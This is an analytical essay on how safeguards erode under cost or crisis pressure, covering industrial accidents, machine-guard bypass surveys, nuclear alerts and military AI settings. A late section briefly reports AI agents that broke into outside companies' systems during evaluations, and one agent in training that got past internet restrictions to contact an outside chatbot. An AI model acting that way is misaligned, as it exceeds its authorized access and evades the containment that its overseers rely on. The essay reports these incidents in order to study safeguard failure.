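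In the official history of the 1962 dispersal, McMullen and colleagues call conditions "not conducive to safety" but the safety record "excellent". On 7 November a safety officer found that Volk lacked adequate runway barriers, a fire-fighting helicopter and enough bomb disposal staff. The next week, Air Force inspectors found nothing wrong with weapons handling at the region's dispersal bases. The only aircraft accident in the region attributed to the emergency happened in Indiana on 22 October, when an F-106 ran into a runway barrier after its drag chute failed in a crosswind. The aircraft probably had a nuclear rocket aboard, because crews had just armed all available interceptors with their main weapons, but the damage was minor.

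A better test is whether organizations learned from their mistakes. The changes to Duluth's klaxon favour the high reliability school. On 26 October 1962 a test missile fired from Florida briefly alarmed operators at the radar site in Moorestown, New Jersey, and orders soon followed to give radar sites notice of such launches. On 28 October, operators at Moorestown mistakenly reported a missile heading for Tampa. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon. The facility that normally warned them about satellites was doing other work for the crisis, and the overlapping radars that should have been used to check their report were out of operation.

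SAC was slower still to correct a bomber route. In August 1962 a nuclear-armed B-52 crew made a navigation error and came within about 300 miles of Soviet airspace. SAC decided to use a less provocative route but had not issued the orders by October, so bombers flew the old route throughout the Cuban missile crisis.

These cases are stronger evidence for Sagan's doubts about organizational learning than for the idea that a disaster was inevitable. The organizations often fixed the fault they had just seen but not the next one, and they could fix only the faults they heard about. Blair writes that weapon engineers and handlers often lacked information they needed to make the weapons less dangerous, although he partly credits them with preventing any full-scale detonation.

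## Bypassed interlocks and alarms in civilian industries

Armed forces keep many violations of their safety rules secret. Civilian industries investigate accidents more openly, and German accident insurers have twice surveyed safety specialists about how often workers bypass the guards on machines. The surveys also cover times when a safeguard was off and no accident followed, which are almost absent from the nuclear record.

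Many of these guards work through an interlock, a device that stops a machine or keeps it from starting while conditions are unsafe, such as when a guard door is open. A worker can often defeat the interlock by bridging a switch with a piece of wire.

### How practice drifts toward an accident

Jens Rasmussen spent decades studying industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained how a workplace can become dangerous without anyone deciding to make it so.

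His starting point is that written rules never settle every detail of a job. People usually write an instruction with one task in mind, but the worker may be doing several at once. Workers fill the gaps with their own judgement, so they rarely follow the rules exactly. As Rasmussen noted, civil servants can strike just by following their rules to the letter.

Three limits constrain the choices that remain. A firm that spends too much will fail, workers can only take so much work, and beyond a certain point cutting corners leads to an accident. Managers demand efficiency, which moves practice away from financial failure, and workers look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures also move it toward an accident. Rasmussen compared the small daily variations in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. Under steady pressure, these variations add up to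 a drift in one direction.

The drift is hard to notice because a hazardous plant usually has several protections against the same accident, and removing one has no visible effect. As a hypothetical example, suppose that a dangerous fault occurs once a year and that three independent barriers each fail to stop it one time in ten.

| Barriers in place | Average time between accidents | Chance of five years without one |
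|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,000 years | 99.5% |
| 2 | 100 years | 95% |
| 1 | 10 years | 59% |

Removing the first barrier makes an accident ten times more likely, but even with two barriers gone, five years without an accident is more likely than not. People therefore conclude from experience that the barriers were unnecessary.

Whether a shortcut is safe also depends on what other people have done. Rasmussen's example was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in different departments had made separate decisions about cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and the choice of port. Each decision made the ship or its routine less safe, but the people making them could not see the combined effect. Once enough protections have gone, an ordinary slip can cause an accident. Rasmussen thought that if that slip had been prevented, another would have caused the accident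 later.

The model's fit with many accidents supports it less than it seems to, because investigators study plants where something went wrong, and almost any plant has some cost pressure and some broken rules. Rasmussen himself said that after an accident it is easy to find somebody who violated a formal rule. To show that drift causes accidents, researchers would also need to know how far practice had drifted at plants that never had an accident.

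### Bhopal and Deepwater Horizon

In December 1984, toxic gas escaped from Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Three safety systems were out of service: refrigeration to keep the stored chemical cool, a scrubber to neutralize leaking gas, and a flare to burn off what remained.

Rasmussen cites court reports on Bhopal as evidence that organizations move toward accidents under pressure to cut costs. Running a refrigeration plant costs money every day, and managers can see the saving from turning it off long before they can see the danger. The case also shows why several layers of protection can give false comfort. One manager may accept the loss of the scrubber because the plant has a flare, while someone else accepts the loss of the flare because the plant has a scrubber.

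On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, the general alarm was set not to sound automatically. The rig's chief electronics technician, Mike Williams, testified that managers did not want false alarms waking people at night. Somebody could still sound the alarm by hand, but this was slower and depended on a person acting correctly in the first minutes of an emergency.

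The motive was less foolish than it seems in hindsight, because a crew that is often woken by false alarms gets tired and learns to ignore them. Fixing the sensors would have solved both problems, but it would have taken longer than changing a setting.

### Chernobyl and the operators' share of the blame

The reactor at Chernobyl's Unit 4 exploded on 26 April 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could still power the cooling pumps. That August, Soviet experts told a meeting in Vienna that the operators had broken a series of rules and switched off protections. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) found this plausible. The group later withdrew much of the accusation against the operators in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report usually called INSAG-7.

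| Charge in 1986 | Finding in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Operators broke the rules by blocking the emergency core cooling | The chief engineer had approved it, as the rules allowed |
| They blocked an automatic shutdown that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required the block at low power, and the shutdown might have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner |
| They disabled the protection against low water in the steam drums | One level of this protection worked throughout |
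| They ran the reactor below a permitted minimum of 700 megawatts | No such minimum existed, though it should have |
| They kept too few control rods in the core | True, and more dangerous than the group had realized |

Operators at Unit 4 could easily bypass a protection by connecting jumper wires to accessible terminals, and the operating procedures allowed this in some circumstances. The group concluded that the disabling of protections had been treated "rather lightly", both in the procedures and by the operators.

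Its best evidence was the emergency cooling, which the chief engineer had approved blocking for the test. The cooling stayed blocked while the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours that were not part of the test plan. The group did not think this affected the accident, but it shows how an exception granted for one purpose can outlast that purpose. The waivers of 1962 similarly had no expiry dates.

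The worst failure may have been in the emergency shutdown system, which nobody had bypassed. It took 18 seconds to drive neutron-absorbing rods into the core. A graphite section hung below the absorbing part of each rod. When a rod started from its highest position, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core and at first made the reaction there stronger. Nearly all the rods had been withdrawn, so the attempt to shut down the reactor probably helped to destroy it.

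Engineers had found this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but never made them. Chernobyl's shutdown system resembled the Minuteman lock with its code of zeros, because it was installed and counted as a safeguard but did not do what people assumed. Unlike the missile crews, who knew the code, the operators did not know about the flaw in their safeguard.

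The operators also had poor information about the rods. The instruments that calculated how much control the rods still provided were about 50 metres from the control console and took 10 to 15 minutes to produce a figure. Operators knew this figure had a minimum, but thought its purpose was to help keep the power evenly distributed. Nobody had told them that going below it could make the reactor unstable.

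The advisory group still held the operators responsible for some decisions. When they could not bring the reactor back up to the planned 700 megawatts, they ran the test at 200 and changed the procedure on the spot. The group called these unapproved changes the most reprehensible part of the operators' conduct, because the staff knew the plant was in a very different condition from the one the test required.

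Anatoly Dyatlov, the plant's former deputy chief engineer for operations, criticized even the revised account. He argued in NEI Magazine that the group had repeated an error about how the high flow of coolant affected boiling in the core. Dyatlov had an obvious interest in clearing the operators, but the group had relied on a private communication from him for part of its revised account. The changes between 1986 and 1992 are also a good reason not to treat any official version as final.

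Chernobyl only partly fits Rasmussen's model. He attributed it, along with Bhopal, to cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment". That phrase doesn't describe a Soviet state enterprise well, although the IAEA's group did find that the regulator was too weak to resist pressure for production. The years of ignored warnings look like drift, but the last night looks more like an alert, because the crew had fallen behind its plan, an authorized exception was already in force, and changes were made within hours.

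### How often workers defeat machine guards

Insurers in Germany's metalworking industry noticed that many serious accidents involved deliberately disabled machine guards, but their statistics did not record the tampering. They therefore commissioned two surveys, which Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues (2006) reported in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* ("Tampering with protective devices on machines").

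The first survey collected 940 short questionnaires in 2004, about 65 percent of them from inspectors and company safety specialists and the rest from other people on training courses. On average, respondents estimated that almost 37 percent of protective devices were defeated. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) splits this into 14 percent defeated permanently and 23 percent temporarily. The company specialists' estimate was lower, at just under a third.

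For the second survey, inspectors examined 202 actual cases, often with the machine operator's help. Most of the machines were modern, with 58 percent dating from 1995 or later. The average bypass took about 12 minutes, and three-quarters needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases, the manufacturer's own service staff had shown people how to do it. The inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near-accidents on these machines, though the bypass may not have caused all of them.

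The insurers' research institute repeated the general survey between 2020 and 2022. The new survey drew 839 respondents from trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, according to *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024 by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organization.

| | 2004 survey | 2020–2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 940 | 839 |
| Industries | Metalworking | All sectors |
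| Unit counted | Protective devices | Machines |
| Defeated temporarily | 23% | 17.2% |
| Defeated permanently | 14% | 10% |
| Total | 37% | 27.2% |

The two surveys are little use for judging whether bypassing has declined, because they covered different industries and the first counted guards while the second counted machines. The reported share fell from 37 to 27 percent, and 57 percent of the later respondents believed that bypassing had declined over the previous decade. But in wood and metalworking, the later group closest to the original one, respondents put the share of machines at 39.6 percent. A machine can have several guards, so this figure could be higher than the original 37 percent even if a smaller share of guards was bypassed.

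Both sets of percentages are also estimates by safety professionals, and neither survey drew a random sample. Someone who remembers a bad accident may guess high, while a company's own specialist may be unaware of some bypasses or unwilling to admit to them. EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) links about 10,000 injuries a year to defeated guards, but such estimates cannot establish a national total. Read cautiously, the surveys suggest that bypassing is common in German workshops, probably affecting well over one machine in ten.

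### What makes bypassing likely

Workers mostly defeat guards that stop them from doing their jobs. In the later survey, 63 percent of respondents named troubleshooting and fault clearance among the tasks during which guards were defeated most often, and just over half named set-up or repair. Workers usually need to see the machine move during all of these tasks, but the guard blocks their view when closed and opening it stops the machine. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) blames manufacturers who provide no safe way to do such work. In some of the 2004 cases, workers could not do the job at all with the guard in place.

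In 2004, the reason respondents gave most often for bypassing guards was lost time. About 43 percent of their answers concerned faster work, pressure to perform or higher output. Lost time also explains why the type of guard matters. In DGUV's survey, 45 percent said that workers often or permanently bypassed movable guards, such as doors with interlocks, but only 15 percent said the same of devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when somebody reaches into it. A light barrier does not have to be opened and closed, so it takes almost none of the worker's time until there is danger.

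False alarms make even an unobtrusive safeguard burdensome. Clinicians whose hospital software shows them many drug-interaction warnings that do not matter for their patients get used to dismissing them, and may dismiss one that does matter. Ignored warnings are harder for an inspector to spot than a bypassed guard, because the warning system still appears to work.

Workers are more tempted to bypass a safeguard when doing so is easy. A bypass that takes 12 minutes, or a jumper wire at Chernobyl, needs little planning and no accomplice. Over 90 percent of the 2004 bypasses were also quick to reverse, which should have made them safer but also let workers restore a guard before an inspection and remove it afterwards. Of the bypasses made for a special task, 69 percent were still in place during automatic operation, when the reason for them no longer applied.

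That last figure probably exaggerates how often people forget or don't bother. Inspectors are much more likely to find a bypass that lasts for months than one that lasts an hour, and respondents in both general surveys thought temporary bypassing was more common. Still, the figure shows that being easy to restore is not enough to get a safeguard restored, because someone also needs a reason to do it.

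Managers often know that guards have been defeated. Half of the later respondents could recall a superior who had known about a defeated guard. Where superiors tolerated the practice, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated guards, compared with 23 percent elsewhere. They also reported resulting accidents about twice as often (37 percent compared with 18 percent). Tolerance may encourage bypassing, but the causation could partly run the other way, since a manager with badly designed machines may have to choose between tolerating bypasses and stopping production.

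Inspectors also rated the hazard from the 202 bypasses higher than operators did, at an average of 4.2 against 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 6. Apfeld and colleagues treat the inspectors as roughly right and attribute the gap to experience. A worker who has bypassed a guard many times without injury, and saved time by doing so, comes to see the bypass as harmless. The table of barriers shows the same false lesson. Operators may know their own machines better than a visitor does, but their years without injury are weak evidence of safety.

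The lack of a record is the least well tested of these factors. Neither survey compared machines that log a bypass with machines that do not. Indirect evidence suggests it matters, since 5 percent of the operators in the 2004 cases did not know that a guard on their machine had been defeated. Workers cannot compensate for a missing protection, or restore it, if nothing shows that it is gone.

The 202 cases show how and why people bypass guards, but not how much each factor raises the chance of bypassing, because there was no comparison group of similar machines with their guards intact. The figures on tolerance and on types of guard do compare groups, but they rely only on the same respondents' impressions.

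### How far the comparison with nuclear alerts holds

The most important difference between factories and nuclear alerts is how quickly safeguards are removed. A factory under routine pressure may lose its protections one at a time over months or years, but in October 1962 the armed forces set aside the ban on nuclear flights by order within a day. The motives also differ, because commanders on alert fear that a safeguard will make them lose a war, while workers on a production line remove a guard to save a few minutes.

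An alert also weakens several protections at once, for the same reason. In a factory, one department may give up its safeguard while another keeps its own, so some backup often survives by chance. But a single order to disperse armed aircraft can remove several layers of protection on the same day, so a simple calculation that assumes they are independent no longer holds.

Safeguards loosened during an alert are in one respect easier to restore than those bypassed in a factory to save money. When an alert ends, commanders have an occasion to check what they changed against any written waivers. The pressure to save money doesn't end, so a factory has no set time to put its guards back. If a superior merely tolerates a bypass, there is nothing to check later, which is one reason industrial standards for managing bypasses call for written approval and a record.

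However, the distinction between drift in factories and deliberate orders in the armed forces is not clear-cut. No emergency forced the closer parking of nuclear-armed aircraft in 1961, or required Minuteman crews to have their own enable code for years. Both practices fit Rasmussen's model well because they made the work easier or launches more certain, while other protections prevented harm.

The German percentages, however, should not be applied to nuclear weapons. A lathe operator often works alone, clears faults every day and risks mainly his own hands. Nuclear crews handle their safeguards under guard, in pairs and under threat of severe penalties, and most never face a fault that the safeguard stops them from clearing. The list of conditions probably does apply. When a rule stops crews from finishing an urgent task, as the two-center rule did at Malmstrom, people will look for a way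 around it.

The earlier example with invented barriers also shows how the two dangers compare in size. A plant that runs for ten years with one of its three barriers missing has about a 10 percent chance of an accident in that time. An alert that removes two barriers for 30 days has less than a 1 percent chance because it is so short, unless it also makes dangerous faults more frequent. If the alert removes all three, the chance rises to about 8 percent, which is nearly as high as for the decade of drift.

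## AI safety settings under crisis pressure

AI systems could lose their safeguards gradually, as factories do, or all at once, as in a nuclear alert. Many of these safeguards are software settings that someone with the right access can change in minutes. No public account describes what happened to such settings during a nuclear alert. The evidence comes instead from older automated weapons, wars against weaker enemies, and disputes over who controls the settings.

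### The settings and who can change them

| Setting | What it does | When loosened | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning threshold | Sets how strong the signs of a threat must be before the system reports it | Reports weaker signs | Technical staff or a commander |
| Required confirmation | Holds an action until a person approves it | Acts unless a person stops it | Operator or commander |
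| Time delay | Leaves time to check or cancel | Acts sooner | Commander, ministry or supplier |
| Refusal rule | Makes the model decline certain tasks | Declines fewer tasks | Supplier |
| Misuse filter | Screens requests and answers with a separate program | Screens less, or nothing | Whoever runs the system, often the supplier |
| Logging | Records requests, actions and changes | Keeps fewer records | System administrators |

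The last column is only a rough guide, because access varies between systems and a ministry can often get a setting changed through its contract with the supplier.

Suppliers already sell AI models with different levels of protection. In September 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, released the same model under two names, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, with different safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the company's cyber filters switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). In both cases the supplier could change the protection without building a new model.

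Changing one setting can weaken another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an air defence system tracks 10,000 harmless aircraft and 10 hostile ones during an operator's ten-hour shift.

| | Strict threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile aircraft reported | 9 | 10 |
| Harmless aircraft reported | 10 | 200 |
| Share of reports that are correct | 47% | 5% |
| Average time to check each report | 32 minutes | 3 minutes |

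The looser threshold catches one more attacker but adds 190 false alarms. The operator still has to confirm every target but has only a tenth as much time for each check. An operator who finds that 19 reports in 20 are wrong may also stop taking them seriously.

### A waiver for "urgent military need"

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. Three senior officials must approve most such weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before use. The deputy secretary of defence can waive both reviews "in cases of urgent military need".

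Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) calls this a significant loophole. The waiver removes only the senior reviews, and the requirements for testing, legal review and "appropriate levels of human judgment" still apply. But without the reviews, no senior official outside the programme has to verify that the weapon meets those requirements. Like the waivers of 1962, this one has no end date and requires no review once the emergency is over.

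Nobody has shown publicly that the Pentagon has ever used the clause. A spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. As Breaking Defense (2023) pointed out, either no weapon had met the conditions for a review or the Pentagon had waived it for any that did. The department later declined to discuss reviews of particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

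On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required annual reviews afterwards. The directive had never before had a fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new text.

Critics expect looser rules, a view the privacy group EPIC makes clear in the title of *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum tells agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but it also requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable. Until the new directive is public, nobody outside the government can tell whether the waiver has become broader or narrower.

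Other Pentagon documents from 2026 point towards faster action. In April the armed forces revised their targeting doctrine without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes a new chapter in which AI is expected to start some actions while people monitor it. According to the chapter, the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the reply does not contradict the chapter's statement about future war.

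On 28 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the use of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. This counts both sides of the decision rule set out earlier, which is reasonable. But an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a joint task force, so refusing takes more work and attracts more attention.

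The memorandum has safeguards too. Officials can give interim approvals only when tests suggest a low or manageable risk, and they can set a time limit on those approvals. Hardly anyone set time limits in 1962. The rules on using these weapons in operations stay the same, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

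One new Pentagon rule makes a protection stricter. Since 8 September, it has required a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical software functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and versions they used.

Even without a crisis, written rules don't always reach the people building the systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, questioned officials from ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that four said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of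 its ten authorized posts by February. The sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects, and some of those were at an early stage.

### Patriot batteries in 2003

Long before modern AI, commanders could adjust how much control humans had over the Patriot air defence system. Its operators can decide on each shot themselves or switch to automatic mode, in which the system fires unless they stop it. Automatic mode is meant for attacks by many missiles at once, when a battery may have only seconds to deal with each.

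During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003, one battery hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both men aboard. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found in a 2004 report that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire and had trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as it changed course.

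On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018), a book on autonomous weapons, that crews kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado was lost so that the launchers could not fire on their own. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired.

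The standby order was a sensible safeguard, but it worked only if nobody made the launchers ready while automatic mode was on. The officer who ordered the launchers to be made ready apparently did not realize that this would also remove the last barrier to firing.

A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded in 2005 that Patriot had operated largely automatically and that crews needed more control. The system's settings suited the heavy missile attacks its designers had prepared for. In Iraq there were few enemy missiles and many friendly aircraft, so even a small rate of mistakes was dangerous.

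The evidence for both accidents is strong, but neither involved a waived rule. Automatic fire was an approved operating mode, so these cases resemble the alert plans of 1962 more than they do the waivers. Even today, a system like Patriot would not need a senior review, because Directive 3000.09 exempts supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks.

In June 2026 Senator Ruben Gallego asked the Pentagon how its revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons from hitting American troops. Gallego (2026) also worried that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into hitting them, because a host country might then restrict American use of its bases.

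### Targeting in Gaza after October 2023

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of an army reportedly relaxing human checks on AI during an emergency. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on a system called Lavender, citing six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers. They said that it rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to armed groups, and that at one stage it had marked as many as 37,000.

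About two weeks into the war, according to Abraham, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. A check of several hundred names had found the system about 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 people were on the list by mistake. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Another said the number of targets depended on the army's threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative.

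The Israeli army denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

The two accounts disagree more about what the system did than about whether there was a human check. An army can require a person to approve every target but allow only 20 seconds for each. A report that a human approved every strike would then be true, but readers would learn little from it about how well the safeguard worked.

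The evidence that Israel relaxed its general rules for air strikes is firmer. In December 2024 the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023, within hours of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the attack but said its forces had obeyed the law. The comparison with nuclear safeguards is loose, because these rules protected civilians from deliberate strikes, while nuclear safeguards prevent accidental or unauthorized ones. But the timing is similar to that of October 1962. Israel's senior commanders, under attack, changed a limit on the first day and passed the decision down to more junior officers.

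### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic argued over who should decide what military AI may do. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted permission for all lawful uses. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February that current models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that the company could not in good conscience agree. Pentagon officials said they had no interest in either use, but would not let a company dictate how the armed forces made operational decisions.

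The Washington Post reported that the Pentagon and Anthropic had discussed using Claude during a nuclear attack on the United States. According to a defence official, the Pentagon's technology chief asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down an incoming intercontinental missile. The official summed up Amodei's answer as "you could call us and we'd work it out". Anthropic called this account "patently false" and said it had already agreed to let the Pentagon use Claude for missile defence.

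Only the people at the meeting know what Amodei said. If the official's account is right, defence against a missile that takes about half an hour to arrive might have depended on someone answering the phone. Then d, the decision rule's term for the chance that the safeguard blocks a valid order, would be high. If Anthropic's account is right, the limit did not apply to missile defence and d was zero. Both accounts imply that nobody should have to negotiate a safeguard during an attack.

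The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The company challenged the designation in court and by October had asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules*.

The June memorandum adopted the Pentagon's position on control. Agencies must make sure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy. An agency head can grant exceptions for up to a year and must report each one to the White House within 30 days. The written waiver for autonomous weapons has neither the one-year limit nor the 30-day reporting requirement.

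The government has a strong argument against giving a supplier a veto during an operation. Voters cannot remove a company's executives, the executives may be impossible to reach, and a sudden change in the software could get people killed. Officers resisted locks on nuclear weapons because of a similar worry that the codes could be lost. The argument is weaker against limits that both sides agree on beforehand, because commanders can account for them when planning.

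Part of Anthropic's argument is that the company that trained a model may understand its failures better than the officer using it. A limit that the government can always remove also does little to protect against the government's own mistakes. The June memorandum doesn't forbid refusal rules or filters, but the government has to approve any material change, which makes it harder for a supplier to tighten them if it discovers a danger after delivery.

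### What developers promised and what they did

Developers' policies also allow them to loosen safeguards. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions are stricter than those on most of the 1962 waivers.

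Anthropic weakened a broader commitment during its dispute with the Pentagon. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

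Both policies make one company's caution depend on what other companies do. This could produce something like Bracken's ratchet. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second can cite that as a reason to do the same, and a third can then cite both. OpenAI's requirement to check that the overall risk does not rise could slow this process, although OpenAI would make that judgment itself.

Later in 2026, however, both companies slowed down when they saw danger. During a security evaluation in July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026).

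OpenAI paused again in September. An agent in training had got past internet restrictions on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests.

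Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. It halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It did this about six months after giving up its pledge, so a company may pause even when its policy does not require it to.

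These pauses are evidence against the simple prediction that competitive pressure always overrides caution, but they are much weaker evidence about what would happen in a war. The decision rule would also favour caution in these cases, because the companies had just seen misbehaviour that raised u, the risk the safeguards were meant to reduce, and a few weeks' delay cost them money but left nobody undefended. In a military crisis, decision-makers would also fear more harm from delay. The companies controlled their own training, whereas a supplier whose model is already inside a weapon would need the government's approval to withdraw it.

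### Human control of nuclear use

No public document shows anyone relaxing an AI safeguard in a nuclear force. Nuclear forces have used simpler, rule-based automation for decades. Most countries keep the details secret, so relaxed settings might never become public.

The US defence authorization act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human actions. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review had gone further and committed the country to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" such decisions. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they did not sign a treaty.

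Trump's memorandum appears to have removed one of several written protections. A framework issued in October 2024 under Biden's national security memorandum on AI prohibited agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear decisions. Trump's memorandum rescinded Biden's, along with its "associated guidance". The public part of the new memorandum doesn't mention nuclear weapons, but it calls for a classified annex and a new policy on AI in national security systems, either of which could contain the same prohibition. The December 2024 law remains in force, and there is no evidence that the change altered how any nuclear system works.

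The word "informing" matters because a president who gives the order personally can still act on a false warning. If someone lowers an AI warning system's alarm threshold in a crisis, more alarms will reach the president, and an attack may look more likely than it is. The 2025 act has clearer protections for carrying out the president's decision than for the warning that leads to it.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that states worried about their ability to retaliate will be the most willing to accept the risks of nuclear automation. They also warn of automation bias, in which people defer to the system instead of using their own judgement. But they expect well-designed automation to improve reliability and give leaders more time, so people can stay in charge without doing every task by hand.

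One Cold War example is the Soviet Union's semi-autonomous Perimeter system, often called Dead Hand, which stayed inactive until someone turned it on. It then monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear explosion and checked whether it could still communicate with the country's leaders. If it detected an explosion but had no working link, it passed launch authority to an official in a protected bunker. A person still made the final decision, but once the system was on, a broken communications link could transfer that decision to a much more junior official.

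Leaders might even want rivals to know that they have reduced human control. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) described a future Russian invasion of Estonia to British members of parliament and members of the public, and each person read one of several versions of a Russian nuclear threat. In some comparisons, people found the threat more believable, or were more willing to give in to it, when an automated system would carry it out. The results were not consistent across all three samples, and survey answers may not predict what a government would do under threat. But they suggest that leaders could reduce human control to make their threats more effective, a motive that hardly applied to the quiet waivers of 1962.

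### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

In October 1962 a written waiver might affect a single air division, and even a worldwide order depended on many separate crews, whereas one software update can change every copy of an AI system. Suppose 100 sites each have a 1 percent chance of getting a setting wrong. If the sites are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 63 percent, but a mistake at all of them is almost impossible. If they share one setting, the chance of a mistake is 1 percent, but a mistake would affect all 100 sites. A shared setting is therefore safer when one failure anywhere would be a disaster, but more dangerous when the sites are supposed to back one another up.

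Restoring a shared setting is also much easier than finding forgotten waivers at dozens of bases. The Pentagon wants to be able to reprogram its autonomous weapons quickly to correct unexpected behaviour, but that also makes it quick to remove a protection. Its directive requires appropriate retesting after a software change, and there may not be time for that in a crisis.

Computer logs could have settled many of the questions about Malmstrom and the Minuteman codes. Logs help only if someone keeps and reads them, and an administrator who can change a safeguard may also be able to switch off the logging. A log can show that a threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.7 on a certain night, but not how many more mistakes that would cause.

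Operators have the same difficulty. The directive calls for clear information about a system's status, so an operator should be able to see whether automatic mode is on, just as a crew that pulled a safety pin out of a rocket in 1962 knew that the pin was gone. The effect of a changed threshold or a retrained model is much harder to see, because the screen may look the same and most answers may not change.

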